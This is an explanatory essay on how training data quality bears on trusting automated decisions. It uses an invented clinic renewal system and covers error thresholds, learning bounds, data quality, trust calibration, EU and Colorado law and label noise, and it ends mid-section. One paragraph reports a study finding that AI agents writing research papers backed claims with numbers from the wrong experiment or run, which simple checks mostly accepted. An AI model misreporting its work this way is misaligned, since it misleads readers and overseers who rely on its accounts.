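# Training Data Quality and Trust in Automated Decisions

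## What it means to let a machine decide

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people that an official, clinician or manager would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, shortlist an applicant, pay a benefit or renew a prescription. Some of this software applies rules that people wrote in advance. For much of it now, engineers instead give a program a large set of past cases, usually with the answer to each, and the program derives a rule from them. Whether an institution should apply such a rule without human review depends partly on the quality of the examples, though people disagree about how much.

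### Consequential decisions and who makes them

A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's health, liberty, income, work, housing or safety. Legislators have begun to write similar definitions into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies the term to decisions about a person's access to, or eligibility for, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. This list is narrower than the general definition because it does not name bail, sentencing or parole. The act exempts routine work such as scheduling, provided that work does not materially influence the decisions it covers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the act's duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them.

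Suppose a clinic holds 10,000 past requests to renew a prescription, each labeled "renew" or "refer to a doctor" according to what the doctor who handled it did. Engineers train a system on these requests, and the clinic plans to let it decide new ones alone. (Utah has pilots of automated renewal, but this example and its figures are invented.) Most requests are routine, such as a patient on a stable dose of a blood-pressure tablet asking for a refill. A few are not, for example because the patient's kidneys have got worse or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with the first. Even the routine decisions are consequential under Colorado's definition, because they control access to health care.

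The clinic could use the system as decision support, with "renew" or "refer" appearing on a doctor's screen and the doctor deciding each request. It could delegate with later review, so that the renewal goes to the pharmacy at once and a doctor looks at it afterwards, perhaps in a Friday sample, and can cancel it. Or it could delegate fully, so that no doctor looks at a renewal unless something goes wrong and somebody complains. In both forms of delegation, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Even under full delegation, doctors still handle referred requests, but the system determines which requests are referred.

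These arrangements differ by degree. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, treats decision authority as a continuum, and participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often described a mixture in which AI did much of the work while people kept authority at the important points. A clinic's paperwork is a poor guide to where it sits on the continuum. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A doctor who has to sign four hundred recommendations before lunch has only formal authority.

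Laws differ on how much a machine must contribute to a decision before they regulate it. The Colorado General Assembly included technology whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, and attached duties once that output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This covers plenty of decision support. The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), California counts a person as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. By that test, the doctor who signs without reading is not involved, and the clinic has delegated the decision regardless of its stated procedures.

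The value of a later review depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a transfer of work, authority, responsibility and accountability, and lists properties of a task that should govern it. Three matter a good deal for the clinic: criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility. Renewals are hard to reverse and hard to verify. On Friday a doctor can cancel next week's tablets, but not the ones the patient has swallowed since Monday. The absence of harm doesn't prove that a renewal was right, since many patients would be unharmed by a bad one.

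### How a system learns from examples

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three forms of automation in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Programmers can translate existing written rules into software. They can use machine learning to reproduce the informal judgements people made in the past. Or they can use it to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and base decisions on the prediction. The clinic's system is of the second kind, because its labels record what doctors did with each request, not what happened to the patient afterwards. It can at most learn to decide as those doctors did.

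The learning itself is fairly mechanical. Each past request enters as a row of recorded facts (age, drug, dose, months since the last appointment, latest kidney test) with its label at the end. A training program then looks for a formula that turns the facts into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a doctor would have referred the request. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the formula is

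s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

where the x's are the facts, written as numbers, and b and the w's are weights. The program starts with arbitrary weights, compares the scores they give with the labels, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, again and again, over all the rows. Neural networks have vastly more weights and a more tangled formula, but the outline is the same. Nothing in the procedure is about medicine. If the labels had recorded which requests arrived on a Tuesday, the program would have tried to fit that.

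To turn a score into a decision, the clinic has to choose a threshold t. The system refers a request when s(x) is at least t and renews it otherwise. Whatever the threshold, the system can make two kinds of error. If "refer" counts as the positive answer, as a finding does in a medical test, then a false negative is a renewal that should have gone to a doctor, and it can injure the patient. A false positive is a referral that the patient did not need. It takes up doctors' time and makes the patient wait, which is itself a risk with some medicines.

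Suppose the clinic judges a false negative to be 19 times as bad as a false positive. Renewing a request with score s then has an expected harm of 19s, and referring it has an expected harm of 1 − s, so referral is less harmful whenever s is above 0.05. In general, the best threshold is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN measure how bad a false positive and a false negative are, provided the scores match real frequencies. Someone at the clinic has to choose the figure of 19, because neither the 10,000 examples nor better data can supply it.

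The threshold matters more than a single accuracy figure would suggest. Take 1,000 new requests, of which 100 should go to a doctor (these numbers are as invented as the clinic):

| Rule | False negatives | False positives | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 96.0% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 5 | 150 | 84.5% |

The rule that lets the fewest dangerous renewals through has the worst accuracy of the three. Renewing everything, which takes no learning, is more than five percentage points more accurate. Anyone judging a system described as "96 per cent accurate" therefore needs to know which errors make up the other 4 per cent. Engineers should also count errors on a held-out test, made up of requests they kept out of training, because a flexible enough formula can reproduce the labels it was trained on and still do badly on new requests.

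### What makes data good

*Beyond accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) treats data quality as more than correctness and examines what people who use data mean by it. Wang and Strong collected 179 attributes from 25 people in industry and 112 MBA students with work experience, then mailed a questionnaire on 118 attributes to 1,500 business-school alumni. From 355 usable replies, they extracted 20 dimensions by factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items which people rate alike. Two rounds of card-sorting left 15 dimensions in four families. The intrinsic family includes accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation. The contextual family includes relevance, timeliness and completeness. The other two families concern whether users can understand the data and whether they can access them.

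The respondents rated accuracy highest. But Wang and Strong, following the quality control literature, define good data as data fit for use by the people who use them, so accuracy is only one part of quality. They describe an investment firm whose managers believed their data quality was perfect, by which they meant accurate. The firm's users could not tell where some of the data came from, some of it reached them too late, and certain figures had no label to show whether they were in dollars, pounds or yen. Fitness also depends on the task. If the clinic's 10,000 records leave out the kidney tests, they might be excellent for billing but useless for deciding renewals.

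Five dimensions of data quality matter most for a system that learns: accuracy, completeness, representativeness, timeliness and known origin. Two of these, known origin and representativeness, are missing from Wang and Strong's final 15. Traceability, which is closely related to known origin, made their list of 20, but they dropped it because the card-sorters could not agree where it belonged and the respondents had not ranked it high. Representativeness does not appear at all, probably because they were asking people who looked things up. A manager who opens one customer's account needs that account to be right, whether or not the whole database resembles next year's customers. That resemblance matters a great deal for a rule fitted to the whole database.

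In the clinic's records, accuracy covers both the facts in each row and its label. Completeness concerns what the rows contain. If the doctor refused a renewal because of something the patient said on the telephone, and nobody wrote it down, the program has a label without the reason for it. Representativeness concerns the set as a whole. Caltech Science Exchange's *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of a bird-recognition system whose training pictures show only North American birds in daylight. Even if every picture has the right label, the system is suited only to recognising North American birds in daylight. The clinic would have the same problem if all its requests came from working-age adults and it then opened the service to a nursing home.

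Timeliness matters because good data become outdated. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* that a model can be very accurate when first trained and less accurate later, as the training data come to resemble the population less. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. A change in prescribing guidelines would cause it overnight. Timeliness also conflicts with coverage here. Last year's requests are the most current, but there may be too few of them to include the rarer drugs. Going back ten years adds those drugs but also brings in superseded practice.

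A value can be genuine but wrong for the place where it is used, such as a kidney result in the wrong patient's row, and finding the error takes a record of where the value came from. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this from a different setting in *Beyond fabrication*. They examined 256 numerical claims in research papers that AI agents had written. Of the claims without proper support, roughly four in five used numbers that existed in the agent's files but belonged to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A simple check for whether the number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these.

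### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Data quality affects whether people should rely on an automated system, which is a separate question from whether they do. Much of the vocabulary for this distinction comes from research on autopilots and control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of automation at risk.

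Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. People often rely on what they trust, but workload, time and self-confidence also affect reliance. One doctor may trust the renewal system but not use it because logging in takes too long, while another may distrust it but accept its output because the waiting room is full. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of trust. Other researchers, among them Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This definition is easier to apply to institutions, since a hospital has no attitudes in the psychologist's sense but its board can be willing or unwilling to depend on a system. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that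 dependence.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability, which they also label trustworthiness. Calibrated trust lies along the diagonal. Above it is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. They add that trust can be more or less specific. For example, the clinic's system might be excellent on blood-pressure tablets and poor on blood thinners. If the clinic trusts it moderately on both, its average trust is about right, but it trusts the system too little on blood-pressure tablets and too much on blood thinners.

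Equating trustworthiness with capability seems too narrow for decisions about people, because a highly capable system can serve a purpose that nobody should have given it. Lee and See's own account of the basis for trust also includes process (how the automation works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it), alongside performance (what it does and has done). Information about training data belongs mostly under process. It helps explain where the system's decision rule came from, but it cannot replace a record of how the rule performs.

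Calibration is hard partly because people misjudge performance even when they watch it. Honeycutt and colleagues had participants give feedback to simulated systems whose accuracy never changed. Those whose system found objects in images thought it was getting worse, and those whose system sorted texts by topic thought it was getting better.

Delegation makes the problem harder. Honeycutt and colleagues note that people using decision support can choose how much to rely on the system in each case, but for a task such as automated driving they must decide whether to trust the system as a whole. A doctor who receives advice can reject one odd recommendation, but a clinic that delegates renewals is trusting the system with requests that nobody has sent yet, so it needs reasons for that trust before it delegates.

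The clinic, like any institution in its position, still has to ask whether patients, doctors and regulators will accept such delegation, and how far good examples can justify it. Acceptance may not match the justification, since patients might happily accept a system that learned from bad records or refuse one that learned from excellent ones.

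## The case for training data as the main safeguard

The most direct argument that good examples can justify delegation has four steps:

1. A learned system has no rules except those it drew from its examples.
2. Good examples therefore yield good decisions.
3. People can inspect the examples before the system harms anyone.
4. So the place to earn trust is the inspection of the data.

Few people state this view so bluntly, but a lot of engineering practice and one important European law depend on something like it. Much of its appeal comes from the claim that people can inspect the data before the system makes any decisions. At the clinic, a pharmacist could check all 10,000 past requests against the patients' notes. At a minute each, this would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. If she found that doctors had often refused renewals for unrecorded reasons, the clinic could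 repair the records or drop the project before any patient took a wrong tablet. The records are also easier to understand than the system. A doctor can judge whether a particular 71-year-old should have had her renewal, but would learn little from a weight of 0.37 on "months since the last appointment".

Most of what the clinic's system does with a given request comes from its examples, but it is a slight exaggeration to say that it has no other rules. Engineers choose which facts go into each row, what type of formula the program fits and where to set the threshold. It is harder to show that good examples yield good decisions, but statisticians have proved a version of that claim.

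### What good examples can guarantee

Suppose the training program chooses from a finite set of H candidate rules, which the engineers fixed before looking at the data. It has n examples. A rule's training error is the share of those examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

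where δ is the chance, which the engineers choose, that the sample was so unlucky that the inequality fails.

The proof starts with a single rule picked in advance. Its training error is an average of n independent right-or-wrong results, like the share of heads in n coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the probability that the training error falls more than ε below the true error is at most e^(−2nε²). But the program picks its rule after seeing the examples, and one of many candidates may look good by luck. The probability that at least one of the H rules has a training error more than ε below its true error is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and so at most H·e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root.

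Suppose each of the clinic's requests comes with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as "another doctor has added a drug". Each rule is a subset of these facts, and the system refers a request if any fact in the subset is present. There are 2^20 such rules, a little over a million. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln H is about 13.9 and ln(1/δ) about 3.0, so the margin is √(16.9/20,000), or about 2.9 percentage points. If the chosen rule disagrees with 4 per cent of the training labels, the clinic can be 95 per cent confident that the rule will disagree with no more than 6.9 per cent of new ones.

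| Candidate rules | Examples | Margin at δ = 0.05 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| 2^20 | 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 2^20 | 1,000 | 9.2 |
| 2^352 (a logistic formula with 11 weights of 32 bits each) | 10,000 | 11.1 |
| 2^32,000,000 (a network with a million such weights) | 10,000 | 3,330 |

The margin depends on H only through its logarithm, so choosing among about a million (2^20) rules widens it by only 1.7 points compared with having no choice at all. But halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to one point for the 2^20 rules would take about 84,000.

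Even 2.9 points is too wide for the clinic. In the invented figures given earlier, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 cut dangerous renewals from 30 to 5 per 1,000 requests, a difference of 2.5 points. The bound also applies if only dangerous renewals count as errors, so a rule that let through 5 per 1,000 in training could let through as many as 34 per 1,000 in use and still be within the bound.

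Data quality matters through the formula's assumptions, not through n, which includes bad examples as well as good ones. The labels have to be correct for "error" to mean a wrong decision. If they are wrong, the inequality still limits how often the system will disagree with labels made in the same way, but that may not protect patients. The examples also have to be independent. A patient who asks for the same tablets every month adds twelve rows a year but hardly twelve separate pieces of evidence, and if the clinic's 10,000 requests were worth only 1,000 independent ones, the margin would be 9.2 points. Finally, the examples have to come from the population that the system will serve. The clinic's examples would not meet this condition if it opened the service to a nursing home.

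Good examples also do not guarantee a small training error. If the right answer depends on something the data does not record, or if none of the candidate rules fits the problem, a system can get 30 per cent of the examples wrong even when the examples are flawless. Statisticians therefore make a weaker claim than the original, which is that good examples lead to a low error rate on similar cases if the training error is also low and the choice of rules is limited.

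This kind of bound guarantees almost nothing for large neural networks. An error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a margin of 3,330 points excludes nothing. By the same formula, a network with a million weights, small by current standards, would need about 13 billion examples to reach a margin of 2.9 points. A network with far more weights than examples can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if they are randomly shuffled, so a low training error is no evidence that it has learned anything general. Yet large networks often do well on new cases. Theorists have found sharper bounds, for instance by measuring how far a trained network can shrink without changing its answers. Some of these bounds are informative, but they all still depend on the assumptions about labels and population.

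Engineers can avoid the problem of size by finishing the network first and then testing it on 10,000 cases they kept out of training. This tests only one rule, so the margin is 1.2 percentage points, however many weights the network has. But the evidence now comes from the test, so someone has to make sure that the test cases have correct labels and resemble future cases.

### What practitioners report

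The view that data deserves more of the effort is called data-centric AI. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) summarises it as the position that improving AI systems takes systematic attention to data as well as to model architecture. The computer scientist Andrew Ng is a prominent advocate. Scale AI's *Doing the data work* (2021) quotes him comparing data preparation to a chef's choice of ingredients and urging that much of the emphasis in AI work shift towards it. Scale AI sells data preparation, so it has an interest in the conclusion. A more important limitation is that the claim is about how to build better systems, so someone could accept all of it and still refuse to let the improved system decide alone.

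Scale AI's evidence comes from a Google Research study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending, road safety and the prevention of poaching. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in or on the United States, and 14 in or on East and West African countries. The interviews, held between May and July 2020, looked for what the researchers call data cascades, in which a problem with data causes a series of compounding harmful effects later on. According to their coding of the transcripts, 92 per cent of the participants had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more.

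| Source of the cascade | All | India | East and West Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Conflicting rewards among the parties | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

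The regional groups are small (12.5 per cent of the Americans is two people), so the differences between them suggest more than they establish.

In one cascade, a wildlife project in India trained and deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predicted locations, and the team learned from them that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. If the patrollers had followed the model, they might have concentrated on the wrong areas and left poachers free elsewhere. Participants in the study blamed such failures partly on incentives, because published work on models led to jobs and prestige far more than work on data did. They also had few direct measures of data quality and relied instead on the accuracy of the whole system. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that early intervention could often have prevented the cascades but was rare.

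This is good evidence that data problems are common and serious in such projects, at least as the people who built them recall it. The 92 per cent figure is a share of participants, whom the researchers found through professional networks and referrals, and does not mean that 92 per cent of projects failed. Because the interviewers asked about data throughout, their results cannot show whether data causes more trouble than, say, a badly chosen threshold. Evidence that bad data ruins systems also does not establish what the argument for inspection needs, which is that good data makes them safe.

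The most common type of cascade often began with data that looked excellent. Developers of models for detecting eye disease, for example, trained them on clean images to get high performance, and the models failed in use when small specks of dust got onto the images. An inspector checking the training images for errors would probably have passed them. Cascades of this type took up to two or three years to emerge, almost always after the system had gone into use. A few practitioners protected themselves by adding noisy images on purpose. One, who worked in health care, described this as lowering the quality of the data set while making the model better. On Wang and Strong's definition of quality as fitness for use, it raised the quality, but nobody could have known that from the images alone, without knowing about the dust.

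Gopinath and colleagues conducted more recent interviews, at firms with more mature data practices. Between April and June 2026 they spoke to 16 practitioners at nine organisations, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, three in telecoms and the rest in industrial automation, data services, consultancy and the training of large general-purpose models. The practitioners judged a data set by whether it could support a particular claim about a system, not as good or bad in general. Their trust weakened when they could not establish where data came from, who was responsible for it or how it had shaped the system's behaviour. One said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", where lineage means a record of origin and changes.

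Their accounts also show that inspection at industrial scale is very different from a pharmacist reading 10,000 rows. An engineer who worked with laser scans of roads said that the automatic checks could miss a misplaced lane marking and that people could not look at every marking. His team therefore trained a model on all the scans, ran it over the same data, and sent the sequences where its output differed most from the labels back for correction. This method finds mistakes that no team of people could find by reading the data. But because the model learned from the same kind of labels, it tends to miss mistakes that the labellers made consistently.

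The usual alternative is to check a random sample. If the clinic checks 300 of its requests this way and finds no wrong labels, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the labels are wrong. Nearly 100 of the 10,000 labels could still be wrong, and they could all concern the same blood thinner.

Some gaps in a dataset would go unnoticed even if someone read every record. A participant who analysed data from vehicle fleets explained that the most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment. His team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which by his estimate accounted for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. Every record might be accurate, but someone has to know how the recorder works to realise what is missing.

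Others described difficulty tracing a bad decision to its cause. In a car where one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, engineers may have to experiment to find out whether the image, the training data or the network itself was at fault. Responsibility is also split. Each team can vouch for its own source, model or check, but nobody is responsible for the whole chain, so a defect can pass through several stages that all look correct.

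Gopinath and colleagues propose what they call lifecycle assurance, in which every dataset, including any that a model generated, carries evidence for the claim it is supposed to support. They have not yet tested whether this improves trust or results. Their sample leans towards the car industry and only one researcher coded the interviews, so the findings are more useful for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are. They also take a more modest position than the one in the four steps, treating trust in data as only one part of a system's trustworthiness, alongside model design, human oversight and organisational controls.

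### Data quality as a legal duty

Article 10 of the AI Act, a regulation the European Union adopted in 2024, sets a duty of data quality for high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses in fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

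The legislators' reasoning follows the four-step argument fairly closely. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, describes high-quality data as vital to ensuring that a system works as intended and safely, and does not become a source of unlawful discrimination. It also warns of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data that it or its successors later learn from, so that an existing bias grows. It allows providers to meet the data requirements with the help of outside firms that offer certified checks of data sets and data practices.

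The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to manage training data, validation data (which engineers use to compare and adjust versions of a system) and testing data with practices that suit the system's purpose. These practices must address the data's origin and original purpose, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what providers assume it measures. Providers must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the cases the system will meet and, "to the best extent possible" given the system's purpose, free of errors and complete. It must also suit the people and the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will operate.

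Many of these duties correspond to the assumptions behind the bound. The duty to state what the data is supposed to measure concerns the labels, and the duties about representativeness and setting concern the population. Article 10 does not mention the remaining assumption, independence.

The qualification "to the best extent possible" is a large concession. The legislators accepted that providers will train high-risk systems on data with errors and gaps, and they set no limit on how many. A provider has to show that it made the effort that was feasible, not that the data was good enough for the decision. For a rare disease, the best possible data set may still be poor. The recital adds that the requirement should not stop developers from using techniques that protect privacy, some of which blur or remove information. The Commission's short summary of the article omits the qualification and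 describes the data sets as "free of errors", but the summary has no legal force. It would be odd to rely on data alone after conceding this much, and the legislators did not, since Article 10 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14.

Paragraph 6 covers high-risk systems built without training, such as an expert system that draws conclusions from medical knowledge written down by specialists. For these, the requirements apply only to the testing data. There are no training examples to inspect, but the provider still needs suitable test cases. The legislators thus treated data both as the source of a system's rules and as evidence of how it behaves.

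The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted paragraph 5 of Article 10 and moved its content, in a broader form, to a new Article 4a. To check whether a system makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, a provider usually needs to know people's ethnicity. European data protection law generally forbids processing such sensitive information, which also includes health, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Article 4a supplies an exception for detecting and correcting bias.

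*Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* (ai-act-law.eu) allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not serve the same purpose. The provider must limit re-use of the data, secure it, control who sees it, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why the processing was needed. Deletion protects the people in the data, but an auditor may be unable to repeat the check two years later.

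The old paragraph covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep some groups from a service. Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary. The final text keeps that test. However, the article does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

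The amendment also postponed Article 10. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products of Annex I. Article 4a is not tied to these dates, because the legislators wanted providers to be able to start correcting bias lawfully while they prepare. As of October 2026, European law permits the use of sensitive data to check for bias, but no provider yet has to meet the data requirements of Article 10.

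One reason the legislators gave for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The standards matter because Article 10 contains no numbers. If a provider chooses to follow a European standard that the Commission has reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers. The standard for Article 10 is a draft called prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of data sets. Work on it began in September 2024, according to the project page in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN. It was still under development in July 2026, as was a companion standard on bias, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

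The scope in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* includes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. James Davenport, who leads the drafting group, presented an outline of the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). The outline has parts on planning, raw data, labels, release and maintenance, and one on keeping testing data independent, which would partly fill the gap in Article 10. Neither the scope nor the outline gives a numerical limit on errors. The group had decided not to standardise the old rule on sensitive data, partly because it was a permission and partly because nobody knew how to turn "strictly necessary" into a technical requirement. Davenport also used his slides to ask for help with measures of bias.

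The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft of a related standard, on quality management, failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments. The standard had been published by July 2026. To speed up delayed AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to skip the final vote on those whose first consultation goes well and to leave any comments for the next edition. If the data standard takes that route, its first edition could appear with known objections unanswered. Once the Commission had cited it, a provider who followed it could still be presumed to have good enough data.

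## When the labels are wrong or answer the wrong question

The error bound holds only if every label is correct, and Article 10 allows for some that are not. How much the wrong labels matter depends less on their number than on how they came about. A clinic whose staff mislabelled a fifth of its requests through careless clicking could still get a sound rule if it had enough requests. Far fewer mistakes could make the rule dangerous if they were all in the same direction. A correct label can also record something other than what the decision should depend on.

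### Random mistakes

Suppose that each past request had the same chance, η, of getting the wrong label, whatever the request was about. Let p be the probability that a request with certain facts should have gone to a doctor. The probability that its label is "refer" is then

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

As long as η is below one half, q rises with p, and q is above 0.5 exactly when p is. So with enough examples, a program that chooses the more likely label for each kind of request will learn the same rule it would have learned from perfect labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) credits the general version of this result to Ghosh and colleagues. With unlimited data, the best classifier for the corrupted labels is also the best for the clean ones, provided that engineers train with a symmetric measure of error. A measure is symmetric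 if the penalties for an answer, added up over all possible labels, come to the same total whatever the answer is. Counting mistakes is one such measure.

The tolerance is even greater with more than two possible labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts the limit for K labels at a noise rate of (K − 1)/K. With ten possible labels, nearly 90% of the examples could be mislabeled, because the correct label would still appear slightly more often than any other. AdaBoost, however, performs badly when labels are randomly flipped. It gives extra weight to the examples it keeps getting wrong, so it presumably concentrates on the mislabeled ones.

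When labels contain random mistakes, more examples are needed. A rule with true error e has an error of η + (1 − 2η)e when measured against the flipped labels, so the difference between any two rules is multiplied by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.2, a rule that is really 5 percentage points better looks only 3 points better. Because the margin in the bound narrows with the square root of the number of examples, the clinic needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples to identify the better rule as reliably as it would with correct labels.

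| Share of labels flipped (η) | Examples needed, relative to clean labels | Clean labels that 10,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 400 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 100 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels widens the margin from 2.9 points to 4.8 for the million or so candidate rules in the earlier example. The square may overstate the effect of the noise in some settings. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) studies people who change in response to a classifier. Its bound for purely random flips grows only with 1/(1 − 2η), a factor of 1.7 at η = 0.2. The square appears in its bound for a type of noise whose rate can vary from case to case.

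The result about the best rule is less reassuring for the clinic, because it applies to a threshold of 0.5 and the clinic's threshold is 0.05. If η is 0.2, q is at least 0.2 even for the safest request, so the system would refer everybody. The clinic could correct this by raising the threshold to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.23, but only if it knew η. It could estimate η by having two people label the same requests independently. If each makes random mistakes a fifth of the time, they will disagree on about 32 per cent of the requests.

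The labeling mistakes also have to be as random as the formula assumes. Engineers often choose between versions of a system by comparing their errors on labels that contain mistakes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that such comparisons are guaranteed to be right only if labeling mistakes are equally likely for every case and are spread evenly across all the wrong labels. If the clinic's staff misclicked more often on complicated patients, the guarantee would no longer hold.

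Doctors' judgements contain random error too, and a rule fitted to those judgements can leave some of it out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used scores on a personality questionnaire to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis from a hospital or clinic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked both the ratings and the formula's predictions against the diagnoses. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they imitated. Even when he fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and compared them with the psychologists on the other 775, the formulas did better 72 per cent of the time.

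Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired or distracted and judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula is perfectly consistent. Another of his results fits this explanation. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings cancels much of their individual inconsistency, and a formula fitted to the average did no better than the average itself (its correlation with the diagnoses was 0.33, against 0.35). But consistency may not fully explain why formulas do better. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear formulas with random weights also outperformed real judges, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. Perhaps adding up the relevant facts is a good way to make such judgements, and the psychologists' own strategies contributed little.

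Either way, a system trained on doctors' decisions might be slightly better than the doctors. In Goldberg's study, the typical correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, so the questionnaire contained information that the psychologists, even as a group, had not used well. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that a model of judges' decisions will copy any misconception the judges share.

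### Mistakes in one direction

Suppose the clinic's doctors sometimes telephoned a patient, sorted out a problem with the dose and then approved the tablets. The old software recorded only "renew". As a result, 30 per cent of the requests that should have gone to a doctor have the label "renew", and no request has the opposite mistake. If this happened equally often for all kinds of request, then

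q = 0.7p

and a threshold of 0.5 is reached only when the true probability is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The system would renew a request that had a 70 per cent chance of needing a doctor.

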